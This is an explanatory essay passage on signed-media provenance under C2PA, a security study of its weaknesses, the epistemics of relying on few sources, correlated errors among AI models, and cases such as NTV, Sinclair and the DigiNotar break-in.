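Using C2PA's format also doesn't require accepting C2PA's decisions about whom to trust. The specifications are open, and developers can use existing software libraries in several programming languages. A university, a newspaper or a government that distrusts American technology companies could write its own checker, and could also keep its own trust list. The IPTC has done something like this for publishers. Few readers would do it themselves, but the possibility limits what C2PA could do with its own list before others stopped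 using it.

Taking part is also voluntary under C2PA's rules, although the new laws leave AI companies less choice. Under the rules, signers can remove some sensitive details, such as location, from a record, and toolmakers should get creators' consent before collecting such information.

A named signer is answerable for a picture, much as Habgood-Coote says professional norms made newspaper photographers answerable for theirs. C2PA can refuse to list a careless company, and an authority can withdraw a certificate. A signature also makes it harder for an impostor to pass off a forged clip as the BBC's.

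Genuine recordings such as the Minab footage may benefit most. A camera's signed record could supply within seconds some of the evidence that fact-checkers had to gather by hand. C2PA suggests that Content Credentials could help prevent the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it harder to dismiss as fake a clip that a trustworthy camera had signed.

### Witnesses without certificates

The people who most need this protection may find it hardest to get. Earlier versions of the rules let a tool sign for a person or organisation without being on a trust list. Since version 2.0, a signer needs a certificate that traces back to the list, and C2PA acknowledges that this may add barriers for small organisations and individuals who want to sign their own work. It also expects that signing tools will not run in pirated software and that some makers will restrict them to newer devices. Small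 newsrooms may feel pressure to authenticate everything they receive but lack the money or staff to do it.

Phones that sign pictures automatically, as Google's Pixel 10 Pro already does, are the most promising answer to the cost problem. A witness who owns one needs no certificate of her own, but Google then vouches for her picture. The Microsoft researchers conclude that a conventional offline camera needs built-in secure hardware to provide high-confidence records. Version 2.3 of the rules gives such devices a way to sign offline with a certificate that reflects their level of security, and the researchers want checkers to find a way to show when that level is low. A protester whose government has shut down the internet could therefore get a weaker mark than a photographer with a new camera in a quiet city.

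Signed media can also threaten anonymity. A record can contain the place and time of a recording, and a companion system lets named people attach their identity to their work. Some creators want this because it protects their rights, but it could endanger somebody filming soldiers. The World Privacy Forum points out that signers can remove only some kinds of information and that a product may not respect the choices that C2PA recommends. C2PA concedes that details a user has deleted may survive in a stored copy of an earlier record. It also warns that governments could misuse the system for surveillance, including by passing laws.

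Witnesses can leave the signed record off their clips, but its absence becomes more suspicious as more people use it. Suppose 100 genuine clips and 25 fakes of some event are circulating, and no fake has a valid signature. If 10 of the genuine clips are signed, an unsigned clip has a 22 per cent chance of being fake (25 of 115). If 90 are signed, the chance rises to 71 per cent (25 of 35). A reasonable viewer would then doubt even the genuine unsigned clips more, because she can't tell a forger from a witness who left the record off out of fear.

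C2PA tells viewers not to treat missing credentials as a sign that something is untrustworthy, and notes that people may have good reasons not to use them. That is fair advice while few pictures are signed, but in the second case above, following it means ignoring real evidence. The World Privacy Forum finds that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust within the system's own logic. C2PA also foresees courts coming to expect forensic proof of video from human rights activists, who might then have to authenticate their footage more often.

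A witness with an unsigned clip can still get people to believe it by giving it to an organisation that will check and sign it. This is close to the outcome Rini feared for witnesses of police violence. People would rely more on recognised newsrooms without anyone having decided that the newsrooms deserve it. How far this goes will depend on whether signing spreads first through ordinary phones or through professional equipment.

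### What a security study found

All of this assumes that the checking works. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues concluded that C2PA's specifications do not achieve their own security goals. They used formal methods, which establish mathematically what a set of rules guarantees, and tested real products. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the US National Security Agency.

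The specifications are meant to guarantee that a conforming checker can detect tampering with a record and changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system needs three more guarantees: that the signer and the checker agree about the time, that two checkers using the same rules and lists give the same answer, and that the signature protects the whole file. They found weaknesses affecting all five guarantees.

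Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon withdrew the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still labeled the image's signature valid, while another checker, Verifieddit, labeled it invalid. Both were on C2PA's list of conforming products, and neither showed users that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate.

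C2PA's rules don't require a checker to find out whether a certificate has been withdrawn, because asking a certificate authority about a signer reveals that somebody is looking at that signer's work. Golaszewski and colleagues think a downloadable list of withdrawn certificates would protect privacy better, but the rules forbid it. Withdrawal is the main remedy when a key is stolen or leaked, and the web has relied on a similar one, as when hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011.

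Some honest files also stopped passing the checks. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates partly caused such failures. Time-stamps are supposed to prevent this, but they are optional. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, so a signature that can be verified for only a year is of little use to them. The researchers also found that somebody could alter certain details that checkers display beside a picture, including its date and, on one phone, its location, without the checker detecting the change.

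The researchers showed that these failures are possible but did not measure how often forgers exploit them. The disagreement over the Nikon image still matters for the concentration of trust, because a newsroom that used only Adobe's checker would have had no reason to doubt its answer, while one that used both checkers would at least have known that something was wrong.

Golaszewski and colleagues are also sceptical of the conformance programme, which they say relies largely on what companies report about themselves, does not examine how a product works or its source code, and sets no security requirements for checkers. In its 2025 reply to critics, C2PA presents the programme as assurance that products validate records correctly, and attributes bad results to products that implement the rules incorrectly. That reply came seven months before the study, so it does not answer the finding that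 the rules themselves are at fault. In the reply, C2PA does recommend including evidence in each record that the certificate was still valid at the time of signing.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specifications, released in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They want C2PA to require checks for withdrawn certificates, protect the whole file and submit certified products to independent security audits. Until C2PA does so, they advise against relying on its records for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. California will require large platforms to start showing such records to the public on 1 January 2027.

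## Reliability and shared error when many people rely on few sources

When large platforms show everyone the same provenance records, one faulty record or careless checker could mislead millions of people at once. An error by a dominant newspaper, fact-checker or AI assistant could do the same. How much this matters depends on how well people would judge what is true without the dominant source, and on whether they would then make different mistakes.

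### Why a layperson often does better to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could track down the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He argues that it is still rational to hold them if he has good reasons to think that somebody else has the evidence. He even concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because a person who tried to check everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to others.

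A viewer would have needed Persian, knowledge of the town and several free hours to check the Minab school videos herself. Factnameh checked them once for everyone. Checking a clip takes the same work whether ten people or ten million use the result, so an organisation with a large audience can afford staff and tools that no individual viewer would pay for.

Hardwig adds that a layperson who picks a lesser expert over a greater one still gets a better opinion than her own. This is plausible for video, since people judging by eye were right only about six times in ten. But she has to pick an actual expert, and Hardwig concedes that her questions would expose only the more obvious frauds. Asking other experts whom to trust would make her depend on them as well.

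In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that Hardwig makes this trust sound too blind. A layperson who can't judge the subject may still have evidence about the experts. She can look at how well they answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests they have and how often they have been right. Goldman thinks their track record may be the best guide. Almost nobody in 2000 could check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows her skill to people who can't follow her calculations.

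News readers can do something similar. On Saturday night a reader can't tell whether a video of a burning airport is real, but by Monday she will know whether flights are leaving, and she can remember which outlets got it right. This works only for claims that later events confirm or disprove, and only if she recognises the source the next time. Established sources therefore have an advantage over anonymous accounts even when both are equally accurate.

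Established organisations also have more to lose from publishing falsehoods than anonymous accounts, which can disappear. People can sue a newspaper that falsely accuses them. This gives newspapers a reason to check damaging claims about people who can afford lawyers, but much less reason to check whether a picture of a storm is two years old.

### One good source against nine mediocre ones

In one hypothetical case, everyone follows one source that is right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video is genuine. In another, the public is divided equally among nine sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

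| | One source, right 95% of the time | Nine independent sources, each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who are wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | 5% | 10% |
| Questions on which everyone is wrong | 5% | 0.002% |

All nine sources are wrong at once on about two questions in 100,000 (0.3⁹), while the single source misleads everyone on 5,000. The other two measures favor the single source. With the single source, people make a sixth as many mistakes, and the majority is wrong half as often.

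The argument for spreading trust therefore depends on universal error being much worse than widespread error, which it isn't for most clips. If a million people wrongly believe that a police officer rescued a bear cub, the harm is roughly a million times that of one person believing it. But if everyone wrongly believes that a government did not bomb a school, nobody is left to demand an inquiry. In this example, the two arrangements are about equally harmful if doubling the share of people who are wrong does eight times as much harm.

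So far each person has followed only one source. Someone who consulted all nine and accepted the majority's answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, although no single source is right more than 70 per cent of the time. With fifteen sources, she would be right as often as the 95 per cent source.

This is an instance of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (if both have an odd number of voters, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

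When each voter is usually wrong, a majority vote becomes less accurate as the group grows. In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, viewers caught only 25 per cent of the fakes that one generator made from real still frames. A majority vote of nine such viewers, judging independently, would catch about 5 per cent.

### Why nine sources are seldom independent

Sources can make the same mistake without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their votes independent, because they may have heard the same lying witness. Similarly, news editors in nine countries may each see the same convincing forged clip and separately reach the same wrong conclusion.

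The nine sources can illustrate this. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a fifth of questions now involve convincing fakes. Each source is right 30 per cent of the time on those questions and 80 per cent of the time on the rest, and the sources err independently within each group. Their majority verdict is now right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, and all nine are wrong on about 800 questions in 100,000 instead of two. Adding more sources would barely help, because a larger majority would be right about nearly all the ordinary questions but wrong about nearly all the convincing fakes.

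The encyclopedia entry calls this a tension between the theorem's two main conditions. Independence is plausible only if questions are grouped by everything that could mislead the voters together, and some of those groups will contain questions that most voters get wrong.

Correlated errors reduce the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If *n* verifiers are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent verifiers:

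*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If five verifiers' judgements have a correlation of 0.6, their average has the same variance as the average of 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judgements. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between verifiers but not the ones they share, so no number of verifiers with this correlation can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones.

Copying is the extreme case of dependence between sources. An outlet that repeats whatever another outlet says adds no evidence, just as a second video from the same forger adds none. Goldman shows that a second believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to repeat a claim when it is true than when it is false. A thousand people who forward a rumour without checking it therefore provide no more evidence than the first person who spread it.

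Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Followers deserve some weight, if only because a careful person's decision to follow a particular expert is evidence about that expert, even if she then repeats everything he says. A newspaper's choice of detection company is therefore some evidence about the company, but forty newspapers that chose it because the others had done so add very little.

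### How often AI models make the same mistake

A person who doubts one AI assistant can easily ask another, so it matters whether the assistants make independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

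Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys, because good models will all choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If the rest reflects real shared errors, people using better assistants will get fewer wrong answers but will be less likely to catch the remaining ones by asking a second assistant.

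A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), reports the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user without outside evidence would have had no way to tell which one.

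*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human readers. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right.

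Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people read differently, so some answers counted as errors were only less common readings. The models tested are also older than the ones people use now. None of these tests used social media posts, about which Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. But two assistants that search the web can still find the same false report. A signed record, a phone call or a cousin who lives in the city is a better second check than another chatbot because it can fail for different reasons.

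Shared error can also exclude people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen AI model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with well under 1 per cent if the employers had ranked people independently. Similarly, if one newsroom's detector rejects a witness's genuine footage, other newsrooms' detectors could reject it too.

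### Whether investigators should hear less from one another

People's errors also become less independent when they listen to one another, even if everyone reasons well. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives an example in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first three people say red. The fourth has drawn two blue marbles and one red. She knows that the first person drew at least two reds, so their two draws combined are tied or favor red, and the second announcement is slight further evidence for red. She says red, and everyone after her does so for the same reason. Fifty announcements may then contain little more information than the first two, and the bag may still be mostly blue.

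In this example, people hear conclusions without seeing the draws behind them. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, simulated groups of ten investigators who either shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs or passed on only yes-or-no opinions. Sharing evidence or averaging beliefs generally made the groups more accurate than not communicating, depending on the conditions, while passing on only opinions generally made them less accurate. A fact-check that shows how somebody matched a street to a map therefore helps other checkers more than a "fake" label does.

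The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing good evidence can mislead a group. In his model, from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each doctor chooses between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

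The new drug is better, but its early results may be poor by chance. If every doctor sees every result, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbors, a few keep prescribing the new drug and their results eventually spread. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree, but they are more likely to settle on the better drug.

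Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that this advantage appears only when the problem is hard. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 per cent. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the drug's success rate was 51 per cent, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original rate, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12 per cent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The ring always reached it but needed 1,977 rounds.

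Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that there are better remedies than hiding evidence. Some doctors could keep testing the drug that seems worse, or the group could require more data before choosing a drug. In his 2025 review, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is, and says there is no general answer to whether more connections help.

Newsrooms face both situations. Checking whether a clip shows the right city is usually easy, so quick and open sharing works best, and nobody can wait a hundred times longer during a war. Establishing who fired a missile is harder. Investigators who accept an early verdict stop looking for witnesses and fragments, just as the doctors stop prescribing the new drug. If a few investigators keep looking anyway, a wrong verdict could still be corrected without anyone keeping evidence secret.

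An experiment supports some concern about concentration. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes how Becker, Brackbill and Centola had volunteers make estimates and then revise them after seeing those of others. Estimates became less accurate in groups with a few people at the centre and more accurate in groups with a more equal structure. Zollman's review explains why centralised groups need not always do worse. Group estimates drift towards the first guesses of the best-connected people, so a central source helps when it is more accurate than everyone else and does harm when it is only better known.

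### Capture and correction

A central source's errors can also be deliberate. To mislead the public, an owner or government needs to control one source in the first arrangement above, but at least five of the nine in the second. The line about Musk and Trump in Grok's instructions, for example, affected every user at once.

A source captured by its owner can still have an excellent overall record. If 2 per cent of its stories concern the owner's interests and it gets all of those wrong, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by getting 97 per cent of the others right. A reader checking its track record would find nothing unusual unless she sorted the stories by subject.

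Goldman therefore recommends looking at experts' interests as well as their records. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but in 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have tested more promising drugs, so this does not show that they changed any results. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, which an outsider can't find by comparing experts.

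Concentration has mixed effects on the correction of honest mistakes. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have heard a false claim pass on its correction, so the correction reaches fewer people than the claim did. A dominant source can partly avoid this problem by sending the correction to the same audience, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

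A small rival can help reveal the main source's mistakes even if it is much less accurate. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a main source that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50 mistakes. An independent rival that is right 70 per cent of the time will contradict 35 of them. It will also wrongly contradict the main source 285 times, so somebody has to investigate 320 disagreements to find the 35 mistakes. If the rival is right 90 per cent of the time, investigating 140 disagreements will reveal 45 of the 50 mistakes. A rival that uses the main source's detector reveals none of the mistakes that the detector caused.

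People might also lose the ability to notice mistakes for themselves. Losing the ability to spot fakes by eye would matter little, because most people are poor at it and the generators keep improving. Finding an earlier copy of a picture, comparing reports and asking somebody who was there are more useful skills, but they take practice, and a newspaper that can get free verdicts from an AI assistant has less reason to pay staff who practise them. None of the experiments on labels followed people for long enough to show whether relying on a label weakens these skills. If it does, nobody would notice the loss until the label failed.

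### What tips the balance

The example of one good source and nine mediocre ones assumed that the good source was right 95 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent. With a gap that large, it is hard to do better than relying on the good source, even if it sometimes breaks down. Suppose a fault or a new owner leaves it right only half the time, and its audience never notices. Over the whole period, its audience would still be right more often than people who relied on a 70 per cent source, unless the breakdown lasted more than 56 per cent of the time. If the good source had been right only 75 per cent of the time before the breakdown, its audience would be worse off once the breakdown lasted more than a fifth of the time.

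The real gap in reliability probably varies by question. A broadcaster with a correspondent at the scene may be almost certain whether an airport is burning, while most of its viewers are guessing. On contested posts, professional fact-checkers often disagree, so no checker can have a large and obvious lead. Concentration is easier to justify in the first case.

How quickly people notice that a source has become less accurate depends on how often events prove it right or wrong. A reader who sees one story a week that events later confirm or refute would expect 2.6 mistakes a year from a source that is right 95 per cent of the time, and 7.8 if its accuracy fell to 85 per cent. She could easily take months to notice the drop. If a source publishes its code, evidence and corrections, other people can look for faults without waiting for events.

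People must also be able to leave a source they no longer trust. A *Süddeutsche* subscriber who loses confidence in the paper can cancel and read another. It is harder to leave a trust list that every phone, browser and social network uses, and harder still to replace Google's SynthID detector.

People who notice that a dominant source has failed may still have no better option than to keep using it if it has won most of the audience and its rivals have closed. This is a reason to fund an independent checker even if few people normally use it. The checker would seldom be more accurate than the main source, but it could expose some of that source's mistakes and take over when it failed.

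## Earlier cases of concentrated trust

The argument for funding a small independent checker has so far rested on hypothetical numbers, but researchers have also measured the effects of concentrated trust in real cases. In 2020, people in many countries turned to well-known news outlets at about the same time. Other studies cover a country with one independent television channel, a company that bought up local stations, and a security firm that every major web browser trusted.

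### The pandemic rise in trust

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and Key Findings of the 2021 Digital News Report* (2021) compares a survey from January 2020, before the pandemic had reached most countries, with one from January 2021. The share of people who trusted most news most of the time rose by six points to 44 per cent. Trust in the sources people used themselves rose by four points to 50 per cent, while trust in news from search engines and social media stayed level. The United States was one of the few countries where trust did not rise.

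Some trusted outlets also gained readers. The analysis covered fourteen European countries. In Norway, the share of people who used VG's website each week rose by nine percentage points. The increase was eight points for TV2 in Denmark, seven for the *Irish Times* in Ireland and five for *Der Standard* in Austria. Public broadcasters did particularly well online, partly because they could send their television and radio audiences to detailed local figures on the virus. Many of these gains came in countries where overall online news use had not grown, so these outlets probably took a larger share of it, as we would expect if people were turning to trusted sources. But the Reuters Institute calls the overall link between trust and increased reach weak. The main winners were big brands that already had a reputation for reliable online news.

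Some of the shift had little to do with how people judged sources. The share of British people whose main source was television rose by seven points to 36 per cent while lockdown kept most of them at home.

The rise in trust faded quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2022) put trust in news at 42 per cent. Trust had fallen in almost half the countries and risen in just seven, although in most places it was still higher than before the pandemic. By 2026 it was a point lower than in January 2020. The gain has gone, but the one-point gap means little because the mix of countries has changed. Ireland had one of the four sharpest falls in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

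Worry about false information rose both when trust went up and when it came down, by two points in the 2021 survey and by four in 2026. Worry alone therefore does not send people to established outlets. The Reuters Institute speculates that heavy coverage of the virus made news seem more factual and left less room for partisan politics. Most people also had the same urgent questions during the pandemic, about infections and rules, and a national broadcaster could answer them.

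Unlike the pandemic, doubt about synthetic media is not about a single subject, and it can extend to the outlets' own pictures, as it did when British readers took a real news photograph for an AI image. The pandemic is a better precedent for a brief turn to trusted outlets in an emergency than for a lasting one. If a forged video set off a crisis, people might well turn to their national broadcaster for some weeks and then return to their usual habits.

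### One independent channel in Russia

The pandemic surveys show which sources people turned to, but not how much difference the source made to them. Russia's 1999 parliamentary election gives some idea of that. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the election results in places with and without the signal.

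Such a comparison misleads if the places with a signal were already different, for example richer or more urban. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe, and argue that the remaining variation in who had a signal was close to random. NTV had taken over transmitters from a Soviet educational channel, so their locations were chosen without regard to the parties of 1999.

Access to NTV cut the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some people who would have voted for Unity may have stayed home instead of switching. Unity won about 23 per cent nationally. Assuming the effect was the same everywhere people could receive NTV, Unity would have won roughly 30 per cent without the channel.

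One alternative can therefore matter a great deal when the other channels take the same side. This is stronger support for keeping a rival source than the calculation in which a less accurate checker exposes some of the main source's mistakes, because the study found an effect on votes. But it did not measure accuracy. NTV's owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, had political interests of his own, and the channel favoured some of the government's opponents. Viewers with access to NTV could compare its slant with the state's version, but they did not necessarily end up with truer beliefs.

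When people have only one alternative source, a government can remove it by capturing a single outlet. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, ending the independence of the national channel that had made the difference in 1999. Five small channels might each have had less influence, but a government would have had to capture all of them.

The comparison with today is loose because few Russians had internet access in 1999. Someone who doubts their national broadcaster now can usually find a foreign newspaper or a chatbot within seconds. Russia in 1999 is more comparable to places where people have few alternatives to the dominant source, such as a war zone with one fact-checking service in the local language.

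### A new owner for local stations

Russian viewers could at least change channel to hear another side. When a station is sold, its viewers may not realise they have a reason to switch, because it usually keeps its name and channel number. Martin and McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019) examines such a sale in the United States. On 1 September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large chain with a conservative reputation, completed its purchase of Bonten Media Group's 14 stations. Ten of them, in seven local markets, broadcast their own news.

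Martin and McCrain collected transcripts of weekday local news from 743 stations between June and December 2017. They split these into 7.4 million two-and-a-half-minute segments and used a statistical model to sort them by topic. They then compared the change at the purchased stations with that at other stations in the same markets over the same months. A busy political autumn would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

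After the sale, the share of time the purchased stations spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to their rivals. The increase was just under a minute in a half-hour programme, equal to a quarter of the average station's coverage of the subject. The share spent on local politics fell by about one and a half points.

Martin and McCrain measured slant by how closely each station's phrases resembled those of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. The purchased stations moved to the right relative to their rivals by about one standard deviation of slant across stations. They estimate that the rivals' language moved left that autumn while the purchased stations' hardly changed. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that the purchased stations would also have moved left if they had not been sold. This is plausible because the two groups had moved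 in parallel before the sale, but ten stations over a few months is a small sample.

The purchased stations lost only about 600 households per programme, from a typical audience of about 25,000, and that loss could be due to chance. Martin and McCrain suggest that people put up with political coverage they like less because it comes bundled with weather, sport and crime. Similarly, a chatbot whose owner had changed how it answers political questions could keep its users as long as it stayed good at writing emails. The audience may still shrink over a longer period. Stations that Sinclair already owned drew about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same market, though Sinclair may have tended to buy weaker stations.

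Sinclair distributed "must-run" political segments, many featuring a former official in Donald Trump's White House, to all its stations. But politics was probably not its only motive. Coverage of the scandals around Trump rose about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which a purely partisan owner would hardly have wanted. Coverage of crime did not rise. National stories are cheap for a chain because it can make them once and show them everywhere, whereas crime has to be reported locally. Coverage can therefore become more alike because an owner is saving money. Newsrooms that all subscribe to the cheapest detection service would also become more alike, without intending to.

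The usual measures of concentration would not have shown the change. Suppose ten towns have four television stations each, all equally popular and separately owned, and one company then buys a station in every town. Each town still has four owners, so a regulator who looks at each town separately finds the effective number of owners unchanged at 4. Across the country, it has fallen from 40 to about 12.

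Regulators have long limited how much one company may own, but these limits may be loosening. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, reported in November that Sinclair was trying to take over the broadcaster E.W. Scripps, and that Sinclair and its competitor Nexstar were betting that the ownership caps would end.

Martin and McCrain measured topics and phrases, not errors, so their study doesn't show whether viewers came to believe more falsehoods. The case is closest to the risk of quiet capture, in which a source publishes nothing false but changes which stories it covers. A fact-checker would be captured in this way if it kept giving accurate verdicts but stopped examining claims by its owner's friends.

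### The break-in at DigiNotar

Signed media depend on the same kind of certificate that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Each browser has a list of certificate authorities, and in 2011 it generally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on the list.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company with roots in the notarial profession, was on those lists. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's investigation report, reconstructs how an intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the certificate-issuing machines, and on 10 July DigiNotar's systems issued the first false certificate. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the logs were generally on the issuing machines and somebody had tampered with them.

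One false certificate covered every address ending in google.com. Google had not asked for it, but most browsers did not check. The chance of such a failure grows with the number of authorities a browser accepts. If a browser accepts 100 and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), provided the risks are independent. Adding a decent checker makes a group safer when people follow the majority of several independent checkers, but less safe when any single checker's approval is enough.

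Mikko (2011), in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, explains that to read someone's email, an attacker needed both a false certificate and a way to reroute traffic meant for Google, which a government or an internet provider can do within its own network. The attack therefore stayed almost entirely within one country, even though browsers everywhere would have been vulnerable to it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

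DigiNotar's staff discovered false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that had stopped working. They revoked the ones they found, but the company kept the break-in secret, according to *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The public found out because one browser, Google's Chrome, applied a stricter test to certificates on Google's own sites. On 28 August, a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. The next day, seven weeks after the false google.com certificate was issued, Paul van Brouwershaven alerted the security forum of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in *google.com certificate issued by DigiNotar and used by Iran government?* (2011).

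Revoking the known false certificates was not enough, because the intruder might have made others that looked just like genuine ones. Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not yet removed it then did so. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

Removing DigiNotar was harder for the people who depended on it. Dutch public services used its certificates, and the government-accredited ones stayed valid until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government had said it no longer trusted the company. The tax administration kept using some after November, with extra security measures. Larger authorities are even harder to remove. In March 2017, Google proposed to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the biggest authorities, after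 repeated failures in how it issued them. Chrome did not fully stop trusting them until October 2018, because so many websites first had to replace theirs.

### Logs that anyone can read

DigiNotar could keep its break-in quiet because only it had a record of the certificates it had issued. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose technical standard came out in 2013.

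1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these promises with the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that has too few. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

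The people who run a log must not be able to rewrite it unnoticed. The log computes a hash of each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could prove that something was wrong. The operator of a log with a million entries can prove that it contains a particular certificate with only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

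If such logs had been in use in 2011, the intruder would have had to either publish the false google.com certificate in them, where Google could have found it within about a day, or leave it out, in which case browsers would have refused it. In September 2015 Google found an unauthorised google.com certificate in the logs, which a Symantec subsidiary had issued.

The logs expose misuse but do not prevent it, and they help only if somebody checks them. Google checks them for its own name, but the owner of a small bakery's website probably does not, unless a hosting company does it for her. Certificate Transparency also depends on enforcement by the few companies that make the main browsers. Their concentrated control makes the obligation on hundreds of certificate authorities effective.

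### Whether the remedies would work for signed media

A public log of the certificates that authorities issue to cameras, editing programs and publishers would be the easiest of these remedies to copy. If an intruder obtained a certificate in the name of a well-known camera maker, the maker could spot it in the log. The IPTC's list of verified news publishers already offers a little of the protection that Chrome gave Google's sites in 2011, because a checker that uses the list does not have to rely on any certificate authority to identify the BBC.

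Such a log would not have helped with the Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image, because the certificate was genuine and the camera was at fault. To catch that, somebody would have to log every signed picture and then find the bad one among millions. A website's owner knows which certificates she requested, but no one knows which pictures millions of customers have taken with one maker's phones.

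Logging pictures would also create a public record of when people took them and with which kind of device. Publishing only hashes would hide the pictures, but a government that obtained a protester's clip could look up its hash and learn when she registered it. The loss of privacy is small for website owners, who want their sites to be found, but could be very serious for a witness.

A forger with a stolen signing key would also not be limited to one country, as the DigiNotar attack was. The forger would not need to reroute anyone's traffic, because people would share the signed file themselves. If a log took a day to expose a false certificate, many people would already have seen a clip like the fake one of Tel Aviv's airport.

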